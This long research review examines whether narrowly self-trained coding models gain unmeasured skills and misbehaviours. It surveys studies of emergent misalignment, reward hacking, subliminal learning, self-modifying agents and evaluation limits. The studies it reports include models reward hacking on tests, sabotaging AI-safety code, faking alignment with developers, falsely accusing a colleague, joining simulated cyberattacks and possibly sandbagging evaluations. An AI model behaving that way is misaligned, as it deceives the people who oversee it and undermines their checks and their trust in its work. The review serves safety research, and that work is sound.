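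Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic credits the unusually fast improvement in its models' general abilities to advances by human researchers. It withholds the details as "research-sensitive", though it says outside reviewers received more detail. The *Alignment Risk Update* describes how Anthropic checked its training tasks for flaws and for incentives to seek power, but the company removed some passages to protect its intellectual property.

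The most useful disclosure would be a count of the reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded the model for finding a flaw, patching one or exploiting one. Anthropic wouldn't have to publish the tasks, because an outside reviewer could inspect them in confidence and report the count.

Anthropic could also say what changed between the early version of Mythos Preview and the stronger one from April. AISI tested a newer version after its first report, and the success rate on its simulated 32-step attack rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which the older one had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the training between the two versions was ordinary coding, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's explanation, but if it included a lot of hacking practice, the rival explanation would be much more plausible.

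A controlled experiment would be better still. A developer could train one copy of a model on ordinary coding tasks and another on a mixture of coding and security tasks, then test both on writing exploits. Researchers have run similar experiments on mathematics, coding and other subjects. The experiment might be too expensive for a model as large as Mythos Preview, and a result from a smaller model might not apply.

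Giving the base model many attempts at each exploit would also show whether it could already succeed occasionally. If so, either kind of training could have made the skill reliable.

### OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI has been more specific about when it began training models to find flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025) reported that performance on one of its main hacking tests had jumped with each of three successive models, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. The company said general progress in its models had also led to jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described the new model as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

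Together, these statements imply that the first three jumps happened without direct training to find flaws, which is some evidence that coding practice improves hacking. But OpenAI could have trained the earlier models on other security tasks, and it was already advertising GPT-5.2-Codex for defensive cybersecurity.

Hacking scores did not spike much when direct training began. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Over the same period, scores rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 38.2% to 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer's desktop. These figures don't show how much of the 10-point gain in hacking came from the new training.

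OpenAI's table also includes GPT-5.2, the general model that the company adapted for coding to make GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on the hacking challenges, so the extra work on coding made no visible difference there. But that work barely improved coding either, raising the SWE-Bench Pro score from 55.6% to 56.4%.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for grading dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this as a precaution and says in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

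### What this means for a narrower model

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's coding models had broad pretraining and broad further training. They can help show whether a dangerous skill needs its own reward, but not what would happen in a small model trained on one domain. Their training text probably contained much of what a hacker needs to know, and a model with narrower pretraining might lack that knowledge. For Flint, these cases are a good reason to run a hacking test, but they don't predict the result.

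Neither company had fully automated its research, either. Anthropic says people made the main advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because staff used early versions to debug its training and diagnose test results. But people still ran the project, and they had chosen to train the model to find flaws.

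If direct training caused most of Mythos Preview's leap, restricting a model to a few domains would look fairly promising, since a model that practised only ordinary coding might not make the same leap. But anyone who can modify the model's weights could easily remove that protection by training it on security tasks. A competent coding model would already succeed at some of these tasks, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on.

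Other dangerous skills may not have grown as quickly as hacking. In the system card, Anthropic says Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models in chemistry and biology, but "effectively similar" to them for judging the risk of known chemical and biological weapons. This judgement about risk isn't directly comparable with a count of exploits, but it fits the earlier evidence that practice at coding helps most with tasks that resemble coding.

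### How people found the skill

Anthropic discovered how good Mythos Preview was at hacking because a team tested it for that skill. The older tests had become too easy. The model solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks published in 2024, and Cheng and colleagues say no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when the model came out. So Carlini and colleagues asked it to search real software for unreported flaws, which it couldn't have memorised. If Anthropic had tested only coding, it would have seen that the model had improved at programming and might have released it as usual.

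Even a direct request can fail to reveal a skill that a model has. In late 2025, Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to analyse a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. According to OpenAI, neither his first requests nor many repeated attempts produced anything useful. He then guided the model through the usual steps of a defensive security review, and within a week this had uncovered previously unknown flaws.

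## Does behaviour outside the measured domains stay the same?

Behaviour outside the measured domains does not reliably stay the same. Narrow training can preserve or raise a model's scores on the trained task while changing how the model behaves in unrelated conversations and tasks. These are changes in propensity, such as becoming more likely to lie, give dangerous advice or sabotage someone's work. Researchers have seen this happen many times but disagree about how common it is and how much it depends on the training method.

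### Insecure code and bad advice

In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. The team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published a version of the work.

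In two control experiments, copies of the model stayed well behaved. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flaws alone can't explain the change. The implied intention seems to matter, since supplying dangerous code for a class doesn't suggest malice the way giving it to someone without a warning does.

A coding benchmark could easily miss this change, because insecure code often works. Some safety tests could miss it too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse openly harmful requests while giving worse answers in open-ended conversation.

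The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions for each field, with one set of correct answers and two sets of wrong ones, and tested the copies on 44 prompts, mostly unrelated to those fields. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank. Training on the correct answers did not cause broad misalignment.

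Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Subtle errors are also harder to spot, so reading through the training data is a less reliable way to prevent the problem.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became more misaligned as training went on. The grader gave only a score for each answer, so the model had no examples of bad behaviour to copy. Coding loops that use RLVR also train models on scores, so they could in principle produce the same effect if their graders reward the wrong thing.

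### How strong is the effect?

Critics point out that the highest rates of emergent misalignment in the original work came from hand-picked questions, or from prompts that made the model answer in a code-like format. Rates were only about 4% to 6% with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. A blogger's *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* found no emergent misalignment in a Qwen coding model, which tended to answer with code instead. The blogger used a memory-saving form of fine-tuning, which may have affected the result.

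But the basic effect is well established. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers have reproduced it in several model families, with different datasets and with training that ranged from full fine-tuning to very small updates.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training changed answers to some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity before training partly predicted which answers would get worse. So the damage seems to depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the new data, and two models trained on the same narrow task could behave differently elsewhere.

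### The persona explanation

The leading explanation is that a model learns to represent many characters during pretraining, including villains, and that narrow training can strengthen one of them. A model can become better at producing insecure code by becoming more like a character who would write it, and that character would also give bad advice about money and health.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

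One of the ten features, which the team calls "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The written reasoning of some misaligned models included references to adopting a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

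These experiments are good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but they don't show that every case works this way. "Persona" is a researcher's label for a pattern of activity. The explanation fits the earlier point about shared weights, since one internal feature can affect answers in many subjects.

The change can also be easy to reverse. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. A self-training loop might undo some damage by accident if it later trained on good data, though selecting on coding scores wouldn't favour the repaired model.

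### Cheating on coding tests

Reward hacking is a more realistic risk than training a model to write insecure code, which few developers would do deliberately. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the intended task, as the models that copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro did.

Training tasks often leave room for this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 305 fixes were merged across 114 collections of training tasks during the run, even though the tasks had been audited beforehand. Some tasks had leaked the answers, and others were broken.

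In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about possible ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through additional training documents. They then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, and it also began cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

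According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model behaved well in chat tests after ordinary chat-style safety training but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

The instructions during training also mattered. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that firmly forbidding the hacks made the wider misalignment worse. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method researchers call inoculation prompting, largely prevented it. Similarly, in the security class result, the same behaviour led to less misalignment when the context made it innocent.

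### Mixed results from replications

Wang and colleagues had already trained a model on reward hacking in real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the hacks. The overall misalignment score was between 4.0% and 6.4% in the runs the team highlighted as most misaligned, and reached 12.8% in a model that had learned about the hacks from documents.

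Much of the increase came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the rules. Two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, trained the same way but with different random seeds, made the false accusation 65% and 39% of the time. The largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed in one version of the experiment and became less misaligned in another.

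In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so correct solutions failed and cheating passed. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment in their experiment, but Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it.

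Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model before this training. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the researchers' combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated views can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change its behaviour.

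Reinforcement learning alone may be less risky. When researchers let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B discover hacks for themselves in a varied set of coding tasks, both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks but showed almost no wider misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code, however, did make both models misaligned. The difference may be because the varied tasks taught them a collection of tricks rather than a more general bad character.

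This makes it hard to say how reward hacking would affect a coding model trained in a loop like Recursive's. The most reliable prediction is that the model would cheat more on similar tasks. Whether it would also lie to users or frame a colleague seems to depend on the starting model, what it has already learned about cheating, and chance.

The change may also be hard to notice. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model trained to reward hack. In simulations of recent incidents in which AI models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, Hacker-Opus took part every time, while the version it was trained from never did. Yet Hacker-Opus looked almost normal in standard behavioural tests. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits also gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the real incidents.

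### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Behaviour can also spread through training data that looks harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to favour owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. When they asked the copy to name its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

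Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. A model trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave more harmful answers, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with obvious bad associations. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A short mathematical argument helps explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Their outputs on an unrelated prompt will differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes per small change in each weight.

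The student then takes one small training step to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs. If η is the step size, its weights change by roughly:

student's change ≈ η Jᵀ(JΔ)

The dot product shows whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction:

student's change · Δ ≈ η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If their outputs differ at all, it moves at least partly in the same direction. If the teacher got its trait from a gradient step, Δ points towards a lower loss on the data that produced the trait, so the student's loss on that data will fall too, even though the student was never trained on it.

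For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and training raises the teacher's first weight by 0.1 and its second by 0.2. On some number-writing prompt, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.5 higher than the student's (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2). If the student then trains to match the teacher's number with a step size of 0.1, its weights rise by 0.15 and 0.05. Both weights move in the same direction as the teacher's, even though the student trained only on a number.

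This calculation doesn't depend on the meaning of the prompt, so removing suspicious text may not remove the trait. The shared starting point is essential, however, because the same change in output could require quite different changes to the weights in a different base model.

The argument guarantees only the direction of one small step, and the step may be tiny. Real training takes many steps and usually uses sampled text rather than the teacher's exact outputs. The mathematics therefore explains how a trait could pass between models, but the evidence that the effect can be large enough to matter comes from the experiments.

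Self-training often meets the condition of a shared base model, because one version of a model produces data for another. For instance, when Recursive compressed Flint, it used the 16-bit version as the teacher. Recursive wanted the compressed model to behave like its teacher, but any unwanted traits in the teacher could also have passed to it.

A model trained to imitate its own current answers has no new trait to pick up, because the model producing the data and the model learning from it are the same (Δ is zero). The risk comes from passing data between versions that have begun to differ. Suppose the fifth version of a coding model becomes deceptive. The developer discards it and starts again from the base model, but keeps the fifth version's correct solutions as training data. Those solutions could pass on some of the deceptive tendency even if every line of code is sound.

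Training a model to behave more consistently can also strengthen its existing habits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines this in models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits, including offering harmful financial advice and agreeing with users who are wrong.

### Agents that change their tools and memory

The studies so far changed models' weights. Agents that edit only their instructions, notes or tools can change their behaviour too, because a rule or shortcut that worked on one task may be unsafe on another.

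In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shuai Shao and colleagues call harmful changes of this kind misevolution. According to *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), Shao's team found that safety worsened after several kinds of self-modification, including changes to weights, memory and tools. But Das and colleagues object that the study compared average safety before and after self-modification, so it couldn't show whether a particular failure came from those changes or from chance.

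SEABench tries to answer that question by comparing each self-modifying agent with one that never changes itself. Both act as personal assistants to a fictional user, whose 89 files include emails, medical information and financial records. The self-modifying agent does a series of ordinary tasks and can update its standing instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off the updates and give both agents new tasks that test safety. They ran the experiment with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, whose weights stayed fixed.

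In the final set of tests, the self-modifying agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases (44%), while the unchanged agents never did. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the self-modifying agents would fail.

Across all the tasks tried during the search, the self-modifying agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24%). Only the self-modifying agent failed on 514 tasks, and only the unchanged one failed on 242. Even this difference of 8 percentage points may be too large, since the search kept rewriting tasks to find ones where only the self-modifying agent failed. The results are good evidence that self-modification can make an agent less safe, but a poor estimate of how often that would happen in normal use.

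The changes also raised the share of final tasks the agents completed to 47%, compared with 36% for the unchanged agents. The agents saw feedback on whether they had finished a task, but never their safety scores. A loop that selected on task completion would therefore have kept many of these changes.

Changes to tools caused failures in 56% of the final tests, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. One agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request. In other cases, an agent turned something it had learned on one task into a rule for all future tasks, and the rule overrode an earlier safety instruction.

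### When an old test score stops being true

An agent can also become unsafe because the world around it changes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly revise small programs that check permissions before acting. Here too, the models' weights never changed. The revisions were meant to make the programs more efficient or easier to maintain, and each one had to pass all the initial tests.

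After four rounds, the researchers introduced a new rule under which permission also depended on a decision made elsewhere in the system. Of the 24 programs revised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then allowed unauthorised actions, while the original programs still worked correctly. For example, a revised program might save money by reusing an earlier permission decision, which was safe until someone could withdraw the permission without the program detecting it.

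The old and new programs had looked equally safe because the initial tests didn't cover the situation where they differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave out work they were allowed to do, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

The researchers then gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection code and another evolutionary system the same kind of task. In 22 of 48 runs, the loop kept an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one, because the unsafe one still had a high score from before the rule changed. Running the new tests on every stored program let the loop pick a correct one each time, although a few of its later choices failed a separate set of tests.

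These were small, controlled tasks, and the researchers chose a change that could break the shortcuts. But real software changes in similar ways, for example when a company alters who can approve a payment. A self-improving coding agent that relies on old scores could keep using a program long after it has stopped being safe.

### Do models keep their stated values?

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, offers some more reassuring evidence. He let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The weights again stayed fixed. Each model did nine runs. It could choose its own aim in three, tried to become happier in three, and tried to improve itself in three.

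Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first rewrite. Models that could choose their own aim wrote 134 prompts. Stroganov searched these prompts for words about domination, deception and seeking power, and found none. GPT-4o still expressed the common values after one run of 101 rewrites.

However, 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four groups of words (about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty) that had appeared in an earlier prompt. Some of these losses may have little effect on behaviour. For example, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 run shortened its instructions from 269 words to eight ("Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."), but the model may still behave much as it did before.

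The study measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behaviour. But Stroganov did compare answers written under successive prompts, and a blind judge had no reliable preference in any of the 20 comparisons for GPT-4o. So the model's values may have looked stable because its prompt rewrites had hardly any effect.

The models also had no outside score to maximise. They wrote their own tests and decided when to stop, so cheating would have gained them little. In SEABench, where agents had to complete tasks and got feedback on whether they succeeded, some changes that helped them also made them less safe. Stroganov's results suggest that rewriting instructions doesn't by itself push a model towards bad values, but they are weaker evidence about a loop that rewards high coding scores.

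## What can tests on a few domains prove about the rest?

Tests on a few domains can prove that a model has certain skills and show roughly how often it succeeds at similar tasks, but they can't prove that it is weak at anything else. A coding score gives some evidence about other skills, because models that code well tend to do other things well too. That evidence is least reliable for a self-trained model optimised for that score.

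### Successes and failures

A model that breaks into a test computer clearly has the skill to do so. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Test results also help predict how the model will do on new tasks from the same set. If it answers 60% of a sample of questions from a standard cybersecurity test, it should do about as well on the others. But real break-ins don't come from a standard set, and a model may do much better at them than the test suggests.

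A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have used the wrong prompts or tools. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite tests of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data beyond its allotted memory. In the first tests, the model exploited only 5% of these flaws. A later project gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first result may have been accurate for its setup, but it greatly underestimated what the model could do.

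A model can also learn while it works. It might have most of the skills a dangerous task requires and pick up the last one from a manual in its prompt. Testing each skill separately wouldn't show whether it could do this.

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a skill, and the evidence is stronger the more often the test reveals the skill in models that have it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a skill or lack it. If the test reveals the skill in 80% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability that this model has it from 50% to about 17%. If the test reveals the skill in only 10% of them, a failure lowers the probability only to about 47%.

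Evaluators rarely know how well their test reveals a skill. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to find out, and that a model's failure on a test is never, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks the skill. That seems about right for a complicated skill tested with a single benchmark, but too pessimistic for a simple skill that a long and varied search has failed to find.

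Evaluators can learn more by looking at why a model failed. If it refused to try, used the wrong format or received only half of its instructions because of a bug, a small fix might turn the failure into a success. A cautious evaluator would make the fix and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. A failure is better evidence of a missing skill if the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea and still did after the evaluator tried to help.

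Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists assumptions that developers should defend before they treat failed tests as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, and they must have brought out its full abilities. A model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the dangerous tasks they stand in for. This last assumption is false if there is an easier way to cause the same harm. For example, a model that can't write an exploit might still get into a company's network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

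A developer that tests only coding can't justifiably assume it has considered every important danger, because it hasn't looked at most of them. Even a developer that runs many tests may miss a danger. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that no human expert had considered.

They are more hopeful about tests for misuse, since evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous skills. For instance, an evaluator might have a version of the model without safety training, while the public can use only the restricted version. But when a company publishes a model's weights, as Recursive did with Flint, attackers have much the same access as evaluators. Ruling out harm from a model acting on its own is harder still, because the model might use skills that no evaluator found or deliberately do badly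 on the test.

### What 100 failures can rule out

If an evaluator picks 100 hacking tasks at random from a large collection and a model fails all of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate on the whole collection is below about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 tasks with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%.

This bound applies only to tasks from the same collection, with the same prompts, tools and time limit. It wouldn't have covered the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo's results, which came from new tools. We also can't use it to estimate the model's skill at chemistry, or at kinds of hacking the collection leaves out.

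Even a 3% success rate can be dangerous. A model with that rate would succeed at least once in 100 new attempts about 95% of the time, and an attacker who can check the results automatically may be willing to make that many. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator used only ten tasks and gave the model each one ten times, the model might fail every attempt at a task for the same reason. In the worst case, the 100 failures would provide only as much evidence as ten independent failures, and the bound would rise to 26%.

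### A bound from learning theory

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) examines how performance in one domain relates to performance in another. Its example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email, the source domain, and then has to sort a new user's email, the target domain. For a coding model, the source would be the measured domains and the target would be some other field.

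Their theorem is about classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Each error is the share of wrong answers in that domain. The divergence, d, measures how different the two domains are for a given family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the examples in each domain, and ½d is the largest gap between the source and target shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains.

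To prove the bound, let h be the classifier in question and h* the one with the lowest combined source and target error. First, h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the share of target examples on which the two disagree. Second, that share is at most ½d higher than the share of source examples on which they disagree. Third, this source share is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these steps show that h's target error is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

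The proof works just as well with the domains swapped, and rearranging the result gives a lower bound:

target error ≥ source error − ½d − λ

Suppose the source error is 0.05, ½d is 0.6 and λ is 0.1. The upper bound on the target error is then 0.75. The lower bound is −0.65, which is no restriction because an error can't be below zero. The classifier could therefore be wrong anywhere from 0% to 75% of the time in the target domain.

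Neither d nor λ can be negative, so the lower bound can never be higher than the source error. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time in the measured domain, this theorem can't guarantee that it will be wrong more than 5% of the time elsewhere. It can guarantee a high error rate elsewhere only if the classifier does badly in the measured domain and the domains are similar. For instance, with a source error of 0.5, ½d of 0.1 and λ of 0.05, the target error must be at least 0.35.

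The upper bound is often useless as well. One way to estimate this kind of divergence is to train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. A classifier could easily tell Python problems from medical questions, so ½d would probably be close to its maximum of 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that making the examples from two domains look more alike may not help if no single classifier can do well on both.

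A theorem about yes-or-no classifiers doesn't apply directly to a language model, which writes text and takes actions. But if good performance in one domain can't guarantee weakness in another even for these simple classifiers, it would be surprising if it could for a much more complicated system.

### Same score, different model

Two models with the same test score can also behave differently outside the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as equivalent, and the paper identifies underspecification as a key reason models can behave unexpectedly badly in real use.

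A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose a model has to predict a number from two clues, x and y. In all the training and test data, both clues equal the right answer, so any weighted average of them is perfect:

prediction = ax + (1 − a)y

The test can't distinguish a model that relies only on x (a = 1) from one that relies only on y (a = 0). If the model is later given a case where x is 10 and y is 0, it could predict anything from 0 to 10, depending on a. The value of a might depend on chance details of training, such as the initial weights.

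Language models that differ only in their random seeds end up somewhat different. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared such models' next-token predictions throughout training. The models quickly became more alike, then sharply less alike. The larger models then slowly converged again, and did so faster the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did.

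The models agreed more reliably on common tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and words with more specific meanings. It is only a guess that skills follow the same pattern, but if they do, copies of a model will differ most on unusual tasks, which a narrow benchmark is least likely to include.

Other results are more reassuring. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally followed a very consistent course, with a few outliers. So a developer needn't treat every new version of a model as a complete unknown.

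But even when training is consistent overall, a single skill can vary widely between runs. Baherwani and colleagues found a skill appearing at different times in different runs, using models of the same five sizes. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, some models could succeed while others failed at sizes well below the point where most succeeded. A developer who tested one small model would probably see it fail, and couldn't know that another seed might have succeeded.

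This is also a problem for some companies whose safety plans assume that easier "precursor" skills will appear well before dangerous ones, so that a model without the precursors is safe to develop further. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order or a long enough gap. A single improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous skill together. Self-training makes it even harder to catch precursors in time, because the model may go through many versions between rounds of safety tests.

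### Can one score predict the others?

The best argument for narrow testing is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 2025, Epoch AI analysed scores on many benchmarks and found that a single common factor, which looks like general capability, explained much of the variation between models. A second, smaller factor was associated with being good at agent tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

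A coding score is therefore evidence about other skills. If we know only that a new model codes much better than its rivals, the sensible guess is that it's also better at mathematics and chemistry.

This correlation weakens the restriction argument. The better a coding score predicts other skills, the more a rise in that score suggests that they have risen too. A developer who cites the correlation to justify testing only coding can't also claim that only coding has improved.

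However, as with hacking and coding, scores may rise together because the skills share underlying abilities or because companies train their models on many skills at once. Comparisons between released models can't easily separate these explanations. If broad training is the main cause, the correlation should be much weaker in a loop that trains only on coding.

A simple model shows how the same benchmark could be a good guide in one setting and a poor one in another. Suppose a coding score is the sum of general ability, g, and a separate part, s, that helps only with coding, while another skill depends on g but not on s. If g and s are independent, each extra point on the coding test predicts this many extra points on the other skill:

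variance of g ÷ (variance of g + variance of s)

Released models differ a lot in general ability, so the variances might be 80 for g and 20 for s. A model that scores 10 points higher on coding should then be about 8 points better at the other skill. The versions in a self-training loop all come from the same starting model and differ mostly in how well they suit the benchmark. If their variances are 1 for g and 9 for s, a version that scores 10 points higher on coding should be only 1 point better at the other skill.

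That would favor restriction, but the prediction can also be too low. Of the three Qwen coding models in the Absolute Zero experiment, the one that gained least in programming gained most in mathematics, so predicting the mathematics gains from the programming gains would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Claude Mythos Preview's sharp improvement in writing exploits would probably also have been hard to predict from the usual relationship between benchmarks.

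### Using the same benchmark again and again

Self-training loops usually use the same benchmark in every round, which makes the score less reliable even for the skill it measures. This is partly because a version of the model can score well by luck. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. If a loop gives such a test once to each of 20 equally good versions, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 9 points too high.

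Another problem arises when a loop uses earlier scores to design new versions, because it gradually tailors them to the particular questions in the benchmark (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*). The usual corrections for running many tests don't fix this, because they are valid only if nobody used the test questions to design the versions.

To see how much this matters, the team had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improve a conventional machine-learning program that classifies types of forest cover. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the loop tested every change on the same 2,000 examples. The team then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 examples that the loop had not used.

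When the loop kept the change with the best score, 75 of about 390 accepted changes across 30 runs (about 19%) brought no real improvement. Another selection method did slightly worse, at 20.7%. Using 10,000 test examples instead of 2,000 helped the best-score method only a little, lowering its share to 71 of about 426 changes (about 17%).

Although about a fifth of the individual steps weren't improvements, nearly all of the total gain was real. On the unseen examples, the best-score method improved the program by an average of 7.04 percentage points, and the reused test exaggerated this by only 0.43 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reusing benchmarks has often caused less trouble in practice than the worst-case theory predicts.

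Their own method, REUSE, tells the loop which change it has accepted, if any, but never reveals the scores. It also demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. The error allowance for each comparison is:

δ = α ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C × K^(p + 1)]

Here α is the acceptable chance of making at least one false acceptance in the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of changes accepted so far, and K is the number of candidates per round. C is the number of ways those p acceptances could have been spread over the earlier rounds. The formula includes C and K because the method has to allow for every history the loop could have followed.

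With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance is about 0.0016 in the first round. By round 100, after three acceptances, it is less than one in a quadrillion. The smallest improvement that the method can reliably detect grows much more slowly than the allowance shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. If the old and new versions get different results on 10% of 2,000 test examples, a new version has to be better by roughly 2.7 points in the first round and 6 points in round 100 for the method to reliably detect the improvement.

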